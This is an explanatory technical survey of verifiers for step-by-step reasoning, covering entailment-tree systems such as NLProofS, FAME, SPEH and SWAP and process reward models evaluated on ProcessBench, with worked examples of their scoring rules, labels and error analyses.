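The human-written steps in EntailmentBank are harder to label as valid or invalid because they include looser inferences. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023) had to train its models on all of the EntailmentBank examples, because a few were not enough to transfer what the models had learned from artificial proofs. A verifier built for template sentences would probably have similar trouble with ordinary language.

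For puzzles like RuleTaker's, a developer may not need a learned verifier. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that state each premise in both English and formal logic. A logic solver checks every step the paper's model writes, and later steps can use a conclusion only if the solver confirms that it follows. EntailmentBank provides no formulas, so a solver would first need an accurate translation of each sentence into logic.

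Finally, the EntailmentBank measure favors the generator's score over the verifier's, because the generator was trained to predict the annotators' steps and the measure checks for those steps. The verifier should give a high score to any valid step, even one missing from the reference tree. When the search uses the verifier alone, it still picks exactly the right facts in 57.8 percent of cases, almost as often as the full system. But all of its steps match the reference in only 30.4 percent of cases, compared with 34.4 percent for the full system. Some of the proofs that don't match may be valid trees that combine the right facts in another way, so the 29.7 percent in the table probably understates how useful the verifier's score is.

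### Human judgements of the steps

Since the automatic measure can't tell an invalid step from an unexpected valid one, Yang and colleagues also checked steps by hand. They took 100 generated steps from each of three systems and marked each step as valid or invalid:

| System | Valid steps |
|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 43% |
| NLProofS without search | 65% |
| NLProofS with search and verifier | 77% |

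The search and the verifier together add 12 points here, far more than the 1.5 points they add in complete trees. This is the more direct test of the verifier, which is supposed to prevent invented steps. With 100 steps per system, however, the 12-point difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between 43 and 77 percent is too large to be chance, but it also reflects the change from one-pass to stepwise generation.

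Almost a quarter of the steps in the final proofs are still invalid. If the errors were independent, about 46 percent of three-step proofs would be fully valid, compared with 27 percent without the search. But errors may cluster in the harder proofs, which would leave more of the others fully valid.

A smaller test suggests that the verifier also helps on human-written sentences when the task includes hypotheses that should fail. Bostrom and colleagues built this task from EntailmentBank by pairing the facts for one question with the hypothesis from another. In the version with distractors, NLProofS scored a random matching hypothesis above a random mismatched one 91 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for EntailmentWriter. But the mismatched hypotheses share few words with the facts, and Yang and colleagues found that a plain classifier could solve the task almost perfectly. The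 test therefore provides little evidence about steps that are wrong in subtler ways.

### The test with ideal components

Yang and colleagues tested whether the generator or the verifier limits NLProofS by giving each access to the reference trees. The ideal generator proposes its usual steps plus every reference step whose premises are already available. The ideal verifier gives 1.0 to each reference step and scores all other steps as usual. They used the Task 2 validation set, where the ordinary system does somewhat better than on the test set.

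| Generator | Verifier | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 37.1% |
| Ordinary | Ideal | 37.9% |
| Ideal | Ordinary | 66.3% |
| Ideal | Ideal | 75.2% |

The ideal verifier alone adds only 0.8 points, while the ideal generator alone adds 29.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that the generator is a major bottleneck. A verifier can only choose among the steps it receives, and the ordinary generator often fails to propose the reference step. Once the generator supplies those steps, the ideal verifier adds another 8.9 points. In those additional cases, the system with the ordinary verifier had the right steps available but selected others. Improving the verifier therefore helps more as the generator improves.

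Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what a perfect component would achieve. The ideal verifier recognizes only the reference steps. If the generator words a conclusion slightly differently, or combines the same facts in another valid order, the step gets its ordinary score, which may be too low. The ideal verifier also passes any invalid step that the ordinary verifier passes. A verifier that judged every step correctly might therefore add more than 0.8 points and would make the proofs more trustworthy in ways that a comparison with reference trees doesn't measure.

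The ideal generator has an unfair advantage because it receives the annotators' own steps, including their wording, and the measure scores proofs by how well they match those steps. A generator that proposed equally good steps of its own would score lower. Part of the 29.2-point difference therefore comes from this advantage, though such a large difference is unlikely to come from that alone.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator should propose more varied steps, even if more of them are invalid, because the verifier can filter those out. The generator currently wastes some proposals by repeating the same premises in a different order. Whether more variety would help depends on how often the verifier accepts invalid steps, since more of them would then reach it.

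Later work improved the generator instead of the verifier. *SEER* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a T5 model of the same size, rewarding steps that contribute to a correct tree. On Task 2, the model completed 34.7 percent of the trees, 1.4 points more than NLProofS. It matched all the reference steps in 39.7 percent of cases, compared with 34.4 percent for NLProofS, but picked exactly the right facts in 53.5 percent, compared with 58.8 percent.

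## FAME: a state verifier that chooses among answer options

NLProofS receives one hypothesis, and on EntailmentBank that hypothesis is always true. FAME builds a tree for every answer option, so most of its hypotheses are false, and it returns the option with the best score. The verifier must therefore distinguish a real proof from the best tree the search can build for a false statement.

### The controller and its three actions

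FAME divides the work among several models. A controller decides what to do next, a retriever fetches facts, an entailment module writes conclusions, and a state verifier scores the result. The controller and the entailment module are both T5 models with about 770 million parameters. The controller reads the question, the option, the hypothesis, the tree so far and up to 25 candidate premises. It then proposes five actions, each with a likelihood. There are three kinds of action:

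- Retrieve: the program searches the corpus, with the hypothesis or a candidate premise as the query, and refreshes the list of candidates. Conclusions that FAME has already derived stay on the list.
- Entail: the entailment module receives the premises that the controller picked and writes a conclusion. The program adds the step to the tree.
- End: the controller declares the hypothesis proved or unproved.

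One of FAME's hypotheses is that plants use chlorophyll to produce sugar in photosynthesis. The controller retrieved facts using the hypothesis as the query, and combined two of them to conclude that photosynthesis converts carbon dioxide, water and sunlight into sugar for the plant. It then used this conclusion as the query and retrieved a fact that the first search had not returned: chlorophyll is a part of a plant used to perform photosynthesis. It combined this fact with the conclusion to derive the hypothesis, and ended with "proved".

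The entailment module also takes the hypothesis as input. Hong and colleagues took this idea from NLProofS, and it carries the same risk of invented steps. The module writes conclusions using three types of reasoning (substitution, conjunction and if-then), and FAME keeps the one that the step verifier scores highest. Using the same verifier to choose a conclusion and then to score that step in the tree favors conclusions that the verifier overrates.

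### From step scores to a state value

The step verifier is a version of DeBERTa, a language model that developers use for classification, like RoBERTa. Its training data combines the human-labelled steps from Entailer with the valid steps in EntailmentBank. To get more invalid steps, Hong and colleagues replaced a premise in each valid step with a random sentence from the corpus. A random sentence is usually about something other than the original premise, unlike the similar replacements NLProofS uses, so many of these artificial examples are probably easy to spot. They make up most of FAME's invalid steps, so the verifier has to learn subtler errors mainly from the human labels.

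FAME combines the step scores with a measure of how well the tree supports the hypothesis:

validity = (scores of all steps, added together) ÷ (number of steps)

support = (similarity of the highest conclusion to the hypothesis + score of the step from that conclusion to the hypothesis) ÷ 2

state value = (validity + support) ÷ 2

The similarity comes from BLEURT, the sentence scorer used in EntailmentBank's evaluation, and the other half of the support comes from the step verifier. If the tree has several highest conclusions that no step has joined yet, FAME uses the one with the best support.

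These formulas don't include the candidate premises, so the state value stays the same whether a retrieval finds the one missing fact or nothing useful.

### Monte Carlo tree search

To look ahead, FAME builds a planning tree in which each node is a whole reasoning state and each branch is an action. For every action, the program stores the controller's likelihood (P), the number of visits so far (N), and an estimated value (Q). It then runs a series of trials, each in three stages:

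1. Selection. Starting from the first state, the program repeatedly follows the action with the highest priority until it reaches one that it has not tried:

   priority = Q + 0.2 × P × √(visits to all actions in this state) ÷ (1 + N)

2. Expansion. The program carries out the new action. The state verifier scores the resulting state, and the controller proposes the next actions, which start with Q and N at zero.
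3. Updating. The new action's Q becomes the score of the new state. For each earlier action on the path, the program takes the highest Q among the actions that follow it and averages this into the old value:

   new Q = (N × old Q + highest Q among the following actions) ÷ (N + 1)

   It then raises N by one.

Suppose a state offers two actions. Action A has a likelihood of 0.5, three visits and a Q of 0.60. Action B has a likelihood of 0.4, one visit and a Q of 0.58. The priorities are 0.65 for A and 0.66 for B. B's priority is higher despite its lower Q because it has fewer visits, so the program follows B. If this trial reaches a state that scores 0.90, B's Q rises to (0.58 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.74, which is higher than A's.

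Using the highest Q is reasonable because a state needs only one continuation that works. But a single overrated state deep in the planning tree can raise the value of every action that leads to it. An underrated state does no harm as long as another continuation scores well, and the search keeps low-scoring actions, so a later trial can return to them. The search is therefore more vulnerable to false acceptance than to false rejection, the reverse of beam search.

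FAME runs 30 trials for each option, with one action per trial. This took about 31 seconds per option on Hong and colleagues' hardware.

### The Moon question

After the last trial, the program selects the best state for each option and calculates

option score = (state value + likelihood of "End: proved") ÷ 2

where the likelihood comes from the controller. Hong and colleagues print the scores for a question about how long the Moon takes to complete one revolution around Earth:

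| Option | Validity | Support | State value | Controller | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.0009 | 1.0000 | 0.5005 | 0.0084 | 0.2544 |
| 30 days | 0.9884 | 1.0000 | 0.9942 | 0.9347 | 0.9645 |
| 90 days | 0.7107 | 0.1792 | 0.4450 | 0.0070 | 0.2260 |
| 365 days | 0.3532 | 0.7930 | 0.5731 | 0.0076 | 0.2904 |

The tree for 30 days combines two facts, that the revolution takes one month and that a month has 28 to 31 days. The tree for 7 days combines the first fact with the fact that a week has seven days, and concludes that the revolution takes 7 days. This conclusion is the hypothesis itself, so the support is perfect. The step verifier gave the invalid inference almost the lowest possible score, but the state value is still 0.5005 because validity makes up only half of it.

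The state value alone would have picked 30 days by a wide margin. The controller's likelihood widens that margin, and on other questions it could determine the answer. If the corpus had lacked the length of a month and the best tree for 30 days had reached a state value of only 0.45, the 7-day tree would have had the higher state value, and only the controller's likelihood could have prevented the wrong answer.

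The controller's likelihood may not measure the quality of the tree. Hong and colleagues trained the controller to respond "End: unproved" in every state for a wrong option, including the first state, which has no tree or facts. For a right option, the correct first action is a retrieval. The controller can therefore learn to tell right options from wrong ones from the question and option alone, as an ordinary question-answering model does. Its score of 0.0084 for the 7-day tree may partly reflect what the network has learned about the Moon. Hong and colleagues varied the planner, the state verifier and the training in their experiments, but always kept the controller's half of the option score, so the results don't show how much of FAME's accuracy comes from the trees.

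### Mean, minimum and product

Averaging the step scores lets good steps compensate for a bad one. The following comparison uses invented scores for two trees, one with three excellent steps and one terrible step, the other with two fairly good steps:

| Rule | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.72 | Preferred tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.755 | 0.710 | Four steps |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.70 | Two steps |
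| Product | 0.049 | 0.504 | Two steps |
| Geometric mean | 0.469 | 0.710 | Two steps |

The geometric mean corrects the product of the step scores for length. For four steps, it is the fourth root of the product, so a long tree doesn't score lower just because it has more scores to multiply.

Under FAME's rule, a bad step also lowers the option score less as the tree grows. If the score of the only step in a tree falls from 0.99 to 0.05, the option score drops by 0.235. In a four-step tree, the same fall in one step lowers the option score by 0.059, which a slightly higher likelihood from the controller can offset. Under the minimum rule in NLProofS, the validity of both trees would fall by the full 0.94.

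The mean has an advantage when the verifier makes false rejections. If the verifier gives a very low score to one valid step in ten, and these errors are independent, about 34 percent of fully valid four-step trees would contain at least one such step. The minimum would reject these trees, while the mean would only lower their scores. The better rule therefore depends on which errors the verifier makes more often. Hong and colleagues didn't compare rules.

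Later comparisons come from mathematics, where process reward models score the steps of written solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests four rules for choosing among sampled solutions. Taking the highest step score did poorly, as one would expect, since one good step can't repair an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) chooses among eight solutions using either the product of the step scores or the last step's score alone. Averaged over the benchmarks, the two rules differed by at most one percentage point for each of the four models that wrote the solutions. There is no settled convention, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for verifiers that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum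 for those with other kinds of scores.

The rules may select different arguments despite these small differences in accuracy. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) points out that different rules can rank solutions differently given identical step scores, and that a different solution may still reach the same final answer. Comparing answers would miss this change, which matters for FAME because its users are supposed to read the tree as the reason for the answer.

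### Accuracy and ablations

Hong and colleagues tested FAME on the EntailmentBank questions with their original four options restored. It answered 67.1 percent of the 340 test questions correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for the version of Entailer that uses a T5 model of the same size. On the 106 questions in the harder category, FAME answered 59.1 percent correctly and Entailer 46.2 percent.

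Part of this lead probably comes from FAME searching the same corpus of facts that the annotators used for the reference trees. On OpenBookQA, which has a different collection of facts, FAME scored 46.6 percent and Entailer 45.6 percent.

FAME's accuracy on the EntailmentBank questions rose to 91.5 percent when it received only the leaf facts of the reference tree. This suggests that finding the facts is a large part of the difficulty, but it overstates how large, because the annotators had selected those facts to prove the right option and the selection gives away much of the answer. With distractors added, accuracy was 78.2 percent.

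To measure what the search contributes, Hong and colleagues compared four planners on the 187 validation questions, allowing each 30 actions per option:

| Planner | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by the controller's likelihood | 59.1% | 62.9% | 50.8% |
| Five actions tried, best next state kept | 62.0% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| Beam search with three states | 64.2% | 67.4% | 57.1% |
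| Monte Carlo tree search | 67.7% | 69.5% | 63.8% |

Monte Carlo tree search has its clearest lead on the harder questions, but there are only 59 of these, so the 6.7-point lead amounts to about four questions. Raising beam search's budget from 30 to 100 actions increased its overall accuracy only from 64.2 to 65.0 percent. This fits how the two methods treat low-scoring states. FAME's state value doesn't measure reachability, so a state one step from completing the proof can still score badly. Beam search may discard such a state, and extra actions can't recover it.

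Removing parts of the state verifier had larger effects. With support alone, accuracy on the same questions fell from 67.7 to 61.0 percent, and with validity alone it fell to 52.9 percent. The Moon scores suggest why FAME needs both. On support alone, the trees for 7 days and 30 days tie at 1.0000, because writing out a false hypothesis scores as high as proving a true one. Validity alone separates these two, but it gives a high score to any valid tree, whatever its subject, so a search could derive that the Moon is a celestial object and get a high score for every option.

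The two measures of support also work better together. BLEURT alone gave 62.6 percent and the step verifier alone gave 64.2 percent.

### Hand-checked trees

The hand check of Entailer's trees on 50 questions also covered trees from FAME and two large language models. A fully sound tree meets all three of the other criteria in the table.

| System | True facts | Valid steps | Conclusion supports option | Fully sound |
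|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | 100% | 66.0% | 82.0% | 46.0% |
| Entailer | 72.8% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 24.0% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 38.3% | 52.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3 | 100% | 23.2% | 72.0% | 4.0% |

If each tree had three steps and errors were independent, about 29 percent of FAME's trees would have contained only valid steps. The actual share was at least 46 percent, so probably either the invalid steps cluster in some trees or many trees have fewer than three steps.

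We can also estimate how often FAME reached a right answer through a faulty argument. A sound tree, one with true facts and valid steps, should not support a wrong option, though everyday inference is loose enough to allow exceptions. If all the sound trees were for right answers, and the sample had the same accuracy as the whole test set, about 46 of every 67 right answers had a sound tree. The other 21, nearly a third, would then rest on a faulty argument.

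Hong and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT from late 2022, giving them 25 retrieved facts per question and asking for a tree and an answer. They answered 86 and 92 percent of the questions correctly, far more than FAME, but few of their trees were sound. The models evidently didn't need a valid tree to find the answer. Hong and colleagues caution that other prompts might have produced better trees. The results are also weak evidence about current models.

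### Where the wrong answers came from

Hong and colleagues also examined 50 questions that FAME answered incorrectly, and assigned each failure to one cause:

- In 40 percent, the tree contained an invalid step, as in the earlier example about planting trees.
- In 32 percent, the hypothesis didn't match the question and option.
- In 28 percent, the steps were valid but the final conclusion didn't support the option, as in the granite example.

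A misworded hypothesis is the hardest of these to catch. In one example, the question was why sound travels faster in saltwater than in freshwater, and one answer option was that saltwater is more elastic. The conversion model turned this into "saltwater is likely to travel faster than freshwater". The state verifier compares the tree with this sentence and isn't given the original question, so even a perfect verifier would check the proof of the wrong statement. The controller receives the question, but its actions can't change the hypothesis.

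The unsupported conclusions are a different kind of false acceptance. "Granite can be used to study the history of rocks on earth" shares most of its words with the hypothesis about the history of organisms, and this overlap can inflate a similarity score. The step verifier's half of the support should have reflected the difference between rocks and organisms, but FAME averages the two halves, so a high score can offset a low one here too.

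The analysis doesn't show whether the right option had a good tree that scored too low or had no good tree. Studies of search in mathematics separate these cases, because a better verifier can fix only the first.

In one failure, an invalid step led FAME to the wrong answer. The question was which two parts of the water cycle are most directly responsible for sinkholes and caves, which form when water dissolves underground rock. The correct answer is precipitation and infiltration, the soaking of water into the soil. FAME chose precipitation and transpiration, the release of water vapor by plants.

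The tree for this choice contains the statement that precipitation and infiltration form sinkholes and caves, which is almost exactly the right answer. It also contains the statement that precipitation, infiltration and transpiration are stages of the water cycle. Its root is the statement that the water cycle processes precipitation and transpiration to form sinkholes and caves. Transpiration has replaced infiltration in the root, although nothing else in the tree connects transpiration with sinkholes.

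The paper gives no scores for this tree, but there are two likely explanations. The step verifier may have accepted the invalid step, since swapping one technical term for another leaves the sentence looking much like a valid conclusion. Or it may have rejected the step, but the other steps' high scores offset the low one. For example, if three steps scored 0.99, the last scored 0.05, and support was 0.95, the state value would be 0.85. Using the minimum step score instead of the mean would reduce it to 0.50, and almost any sound tree for the right option would have scored higher.

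### Training on trees that the verifier selected

The verifier's errors also affect the controller's training. Hong and colleagues first trained the controller to imitate the actions that build EntailmentBank's reference trees, one for each right option. But a hypothesis can have several valid proofs, and the dataset has no examples of what to do with a wrong option. They therefore had the controller generate its own training data. For a wrong option, "End: unproved" is always the correct response. For a right option, they kept the action sequence if the final state value was above 0.98. They then retrained the controller on the enlarged data and repeated the process until accuracy stopped improving, typically after five rounds.

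In a manual check of 100 of the selected sequences, 61 built the reference tree, 30 built a different but valid tree, and 9 built an invalid tree. Given the sample size, the true share of invalid trees could plausibly be from 5 to 16 percent.

These nine invalid trees got through because the verifier gave high scores to wrong steps. Averaging can't explain them, because a state value above 0.98 requires a validity above 0.96, even with perfect support. In a four-step tree, every step must then score above 0.84. A somewhat stricter threshold might not have removed these trees.

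Each of these sequences becomes a series of training examples, which pair a state with the action that the controller should take there. The controller doesn't write conclusions, so it doesn't learn the invalid inference directly. It learns to pick the premises from which the entailment module wrote the bad conclusion, and to declare the result proved. This affects later questions in two ways:

- The likelihood of similar actions rises, so the search visits them earlier and more often.
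- The likelihood of "End: proved" rises for similar trees, which raises the controller's half of the option score.

The second effect weakens the safeguard in the Moon example, where the controller and the step verifier both gave the 7-day tree very low scores. The two are less likely to disagree about errors that the verifier let into the controller's training data. The verifier doesn't change between rounds, so it will probably pass the same kinds of error again when the retrained controller produces more of them.

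The method still improved accuracy overall. The 30 valid alternatives trained the controller on proofs that the dataset lacks, and every wrong option provided a correctly labelled example. Hong and colleagues didn't train a controller without the invalid sequences, so it is unknown how much the 9 percent reduced accuracy.

### Error detection and planned graphs

Two later systems change how the search handles bad steps. The first is SPEH, from *Step Feasibility-Aware and Error-Correctable Entailment Tree Generation* (Song, Wu and Cai, 2024), which addresses valid steps that leave the proof stuck. Each step in its search uses up its premises, so the conclusion has to preserve whatever later steps need. For example, if three facts all mention an object and the hypothesis needs that term only at the end, an early conclusion that drops it can block the proof. Entailment trees therefore have a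 reachability problem, as the Game of 24 does.

SPEH trains its step scorer to favor steps near the root of the reference tree because their conclusions are closer to the goal. To recover from mistakes, it also keeps the states from the previous round as candidates alongside the new ones. A classifier first estimates whether each state belongs to a correct proof, and the program discards those below the median. A second scorer then ranks the rest. It is trained to rank a correct new state above the correct state before it, and both above any incorrect state. If all the new steps are bad, the earlier state should rank first, and the search continues from there. The median is a crude filter because it removes about half of the candidates even when all of them are correct.

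On Task 1 of EntailmentBank, SPEH matched 37.7 percent of the complete reference trees. MetGen, the system it extends, matched 36.5 percent, or about four fewer of the 340 trees, and NLProofS matched 38.9 percent. In a version of SPEH with a smaller model, removing the error handling lowered the result from 35.9 to 34.7 percent. SPEH can't build steps with more than two premises, which rules out a complete match for about 26 percent of the test trees. Song and colleagues tested SPEH only on true hypotheses, so the results don't show whether its error detection would stop a system like FAME from proving a wrong option.

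*Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning with an Accurate World Model* (Xiong, Payani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second system, SWAP, which makes larger changes. A language model draws up several plans before it starts reasoning. One copy of the model then proposes actions, and another predicts how each action would change an entailment graph, which is like a reasoning tree except that several later steps can use the same conclusion. A discriminator compares small groups of candidates instead of scoring each one separately. It explains how the candidates in a group differ and gives the best one a point, and the candidates with the most points are kept. Xiong and colleagues argue that a single number oversimplifies a complex judgement, and that separate scores may not be comparable without calibration.

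SWAP was tested with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on several benchmarks. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, it answered 79.2 percent correctly, while a model trained on written solutions reached 71.4 percent with a majority vote over 32 attempts. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, SWAP scored 43.2 percent, while the better of two process reward models scored 34.6 percent.

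SWAP scored 69.1 percent on FOLIO without its planning search, so the search accounts for about ten points. Removing the graph information from training lowered the score to 74.6 percent. Xiong and colleagues didn't test SWAP with separate scores in place of comparisons, so the comparisons' contribution is unclear. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the search generated about 12,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with 5,200 for majority voting, and raised accuracy from 87.3 to 92.6 percent.

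Xiong and colleagues also checked 100 of SWAP's FOLIO graphs by hand. Every node was correct in 68 graphs, but the final answer was correct in 81, so at least 13 correct answers came with a flawed graph. Before the discriminator compares the candidates, SWAP runs what the paper calls symbolic verification, which checks only the graph's form, looking for badly formatted nodes, circular dependencies and disconnected statements. FAME's conclusion that planting a tree harms the environment would pass, because the reasoning step names its premises correctly and the graph has no loops.

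## ProcessBench and Hard2Verify: finding the first wrong step in mathematics

FAME checks steps in everyday language, where people often disagree about whether one statement follows from another. In mathematics, most steps are clearly right or wrong, and a program can compare the final answer with a known one. This makes it easier to collect training data for a verifier and to measure how many errors it finds.

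Process reward models (PRMs), the usual verifiers in mathematics, score each step from 0 to 1. A written solution rarely shows which earlier lines a step relies on, so a PRM takes as input the problem and everything up to and including the step. The verifier in NLProofS, by contrast, takes only the step's premises and conclusion. The developer sets a threshold, and the first step that scores below it counts as the first wrong step. If no step does, the solution counts as correct.

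### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

The most direct way to train a PRM is to pay people to mark steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset with about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps are ambiguous, and developers can decide later whether to treat them as right or wrong. Such labels are expensive and imperfect. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75 percent of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

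*Math-Shepherd* (2023) does without annotators. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. With K continuations, the step can get either of two labels:

soft label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) ÷ K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

Both labels measure reachability, and the soft label estimates the same quantity as an outcome value model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should instead judge whether the step itself is correct.

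### How a wrong step gets a good label

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) discusses a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A model's solution correctly divides by 3 and then by 7, which leaves 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the largest prime factor is 37 and the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

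Suppose we cut this solution off right after the false claim and sample eight continuations. Six of them add 3 and 481. The other two check 481 again, find its factors and answer 40, which is correct. The soft label is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step. The two continuations succeeded by rejecting the step, but hard labeling counts them as evidence that the step was correct.

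If each of the eight continuations independently has a 20 percent chance of correcting the error, at least one will do so 83 percent of the time. More wrong steps therefore get a good label when the solver is better at correcting its own errors. The opposite labeling error occurs on hard problems. If the solver has only a 5 percent chance of reaching the right answer from a correct step, all eight continuations fail 66 percent of the time, and the step gets a label of 0.

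Xie and colleagues found both kinds of error in a PRM they had trained on hard labels. On a scale of 0 to 100, the PRM scored a step that wrongly treats 481 as prime at 88.9. In another solution, it scored a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to decimal 23 at only 40.3.

To reduce the first error, they have a language model read every successful continuation and check whether a later step explicitly revises or contradicts the step being labeled. If one does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the example, both successful continuations would count as failures, and the hard label would change from 1 to 0.

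Xie and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human labels from PRM800K. When a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the correction raised the labels' accuracy from 61.0 percent to 68.2 or 71.0 percent, depending on the size of the judge. They tried seven models for writing the continuations, and the corrected labels were never more than 71 percent accurate, partly because the correction does not fix the labels of correct steps from which the solver fails to reach the right answer.

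### Why tests ask for the first error

One test case in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to rewrite cos 208° as cos(−28°). In the next step, it uses the fact that cosine has the same value for an angle and its negative to get cos 28°.

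That last step applies a true rule correctly but reaches the false result that cos 208° equals cos 28°. (The correct n is 152.) Careful annotators could disagree about whether the step is right because it follows from the line before, or wrong because the solution already contains an error. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only for the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids it by labelling the beginnings of solutions instead of single steps. Once a beginning contains an error, every longer beginning contains it too, so the labels can change only once. Scoring the later steps separately requires a rule for inherited errors, which a method called ARES is meant to provide.

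### ProcessBench and its F1 score

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to competition problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets have the hardest problems. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. The models divided their text into steps very differently, so another model changed the paragraph breaks to make each step one complete piece of reasoning.

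The annotators, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, looked for four main kinds of error: mathematical errors such as miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. They found the work hard even with a reference solution. Three annotators marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the most debatable errors, and a verifier would probably do worse on an unfiltered set.

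Half of the solutions in each part of ProcessBench have a correct final answer. Among those solutions, the share with a wrong step is 3.5 percent in GSM8K, 18.8 percent in MATH, 32.2 percent in OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent in Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a correct answer is weak evidence that the solution is sound.

A verifier has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. On a faulty solution, it succeeds only if it names exactly the right step. The score combines its accuracy on the two kinds of solution with a harmonic mean:

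F1 = 2 × (accuracy on correct solutions) × (accuracy on faulty solutions) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

If a verifier passes 90 percent of the correct solutions and finds the first error in 40 percent of the faulty ones, its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 55 percent, whereas the ordinary average would be 65 percent. A verifier that passes every solution has an F1 of zero because it finds none of the errors. EntailmentBank's evaluation uses a different F1.

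### What the labels do to the score

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs of the same size on different kinds of labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and with best-of-8 selection, where only the final answer of the chosen solution counts.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, existing data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
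| Sampled continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best F1 with the least data. The order is almost reversed for best-of-8, although the differences are small. A majority vote reached 66.2 percent on best-of-8 without any verifier. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 rewards a PRM for choosing a solution with the right answer even when its steps are wrong, so a PRM can do well without finding errors.

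The PRM trained on newly sampled continuations did especially badly on OlympiadBench. It found the first error in 12.7 percent of the faulty solutions and accepted only 41.3 percent of the correct ones. Reachability labels could cause this, because the solver often fails on hard problems even from a correct position.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the sampled continuations and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40 percent of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used this filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which averages 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

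In January 2026, Xie and colleagues instead used the PRM to correct its own training labels. Their PRM averaged 30.4 with ordinary hard labels and 44.3 after the correction for revised steps. They then replaced each label with the trained PRM's score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount, and retrained. After three rounds, the average was 57.4. They assume that when the two disagree strongly, the label is more often wrong than the PRM. The improvement suggests that this was usually true, though it wasn't obvious given that nearly a third of the labels were wrong. The method can't remove errors that the labels and the PRM share.

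### Training without step labels

Two methods from 2026 avoid step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM from final answers. After each step, the PRM predicts the probability p that the solution so far contains an error. Training compares a weighted average of these predictions with whether the final answer was wrong. Each prediction's weight is proportional to e^(p/α), so higher predictions count for more, especially when α is small.

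If the predictions for a three-step solution are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their plain average is 0.37. The weighted average is 0.52 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. When only the highest prediction was used, the PRM learned to make useful predictions only for the complete solution and gave every partial solution the same trivial value, even though using the highest prediction matches the idea that one error spoils the solution.

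In June 2026, this PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, while one trained from the same base model on *Math-Shepherd* labels averaged 27.8. Part of its remaining weakness comes from a training signal in which a faulty solution counts as error-free if its final answer is correct. The PRM scored 65.7 on GSM8K and only 19.9 on Omni-MATH, although its training data also contained easier problems than Omni-MATH does.

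*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) uses neither step labels nor final answers. Its training signal comes from the probabilities that a general language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. To score a possible first error, the program puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the suspected one, then multiplies the probabilities of these signs. (The paper adds their logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

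Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.8 after step 3. The four possible results score as follows:

- First error at step 1: 0.1
- First error at step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- First error at step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054
- No error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216

One method uses a language model to score several solutions together in one long input, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. It then trains a process reward model (PRM) to choose first-error positions with high joint scores. The joint score can be misleadingly high when every solution has its error at the same position, so the developers added a correction. The trained PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately.

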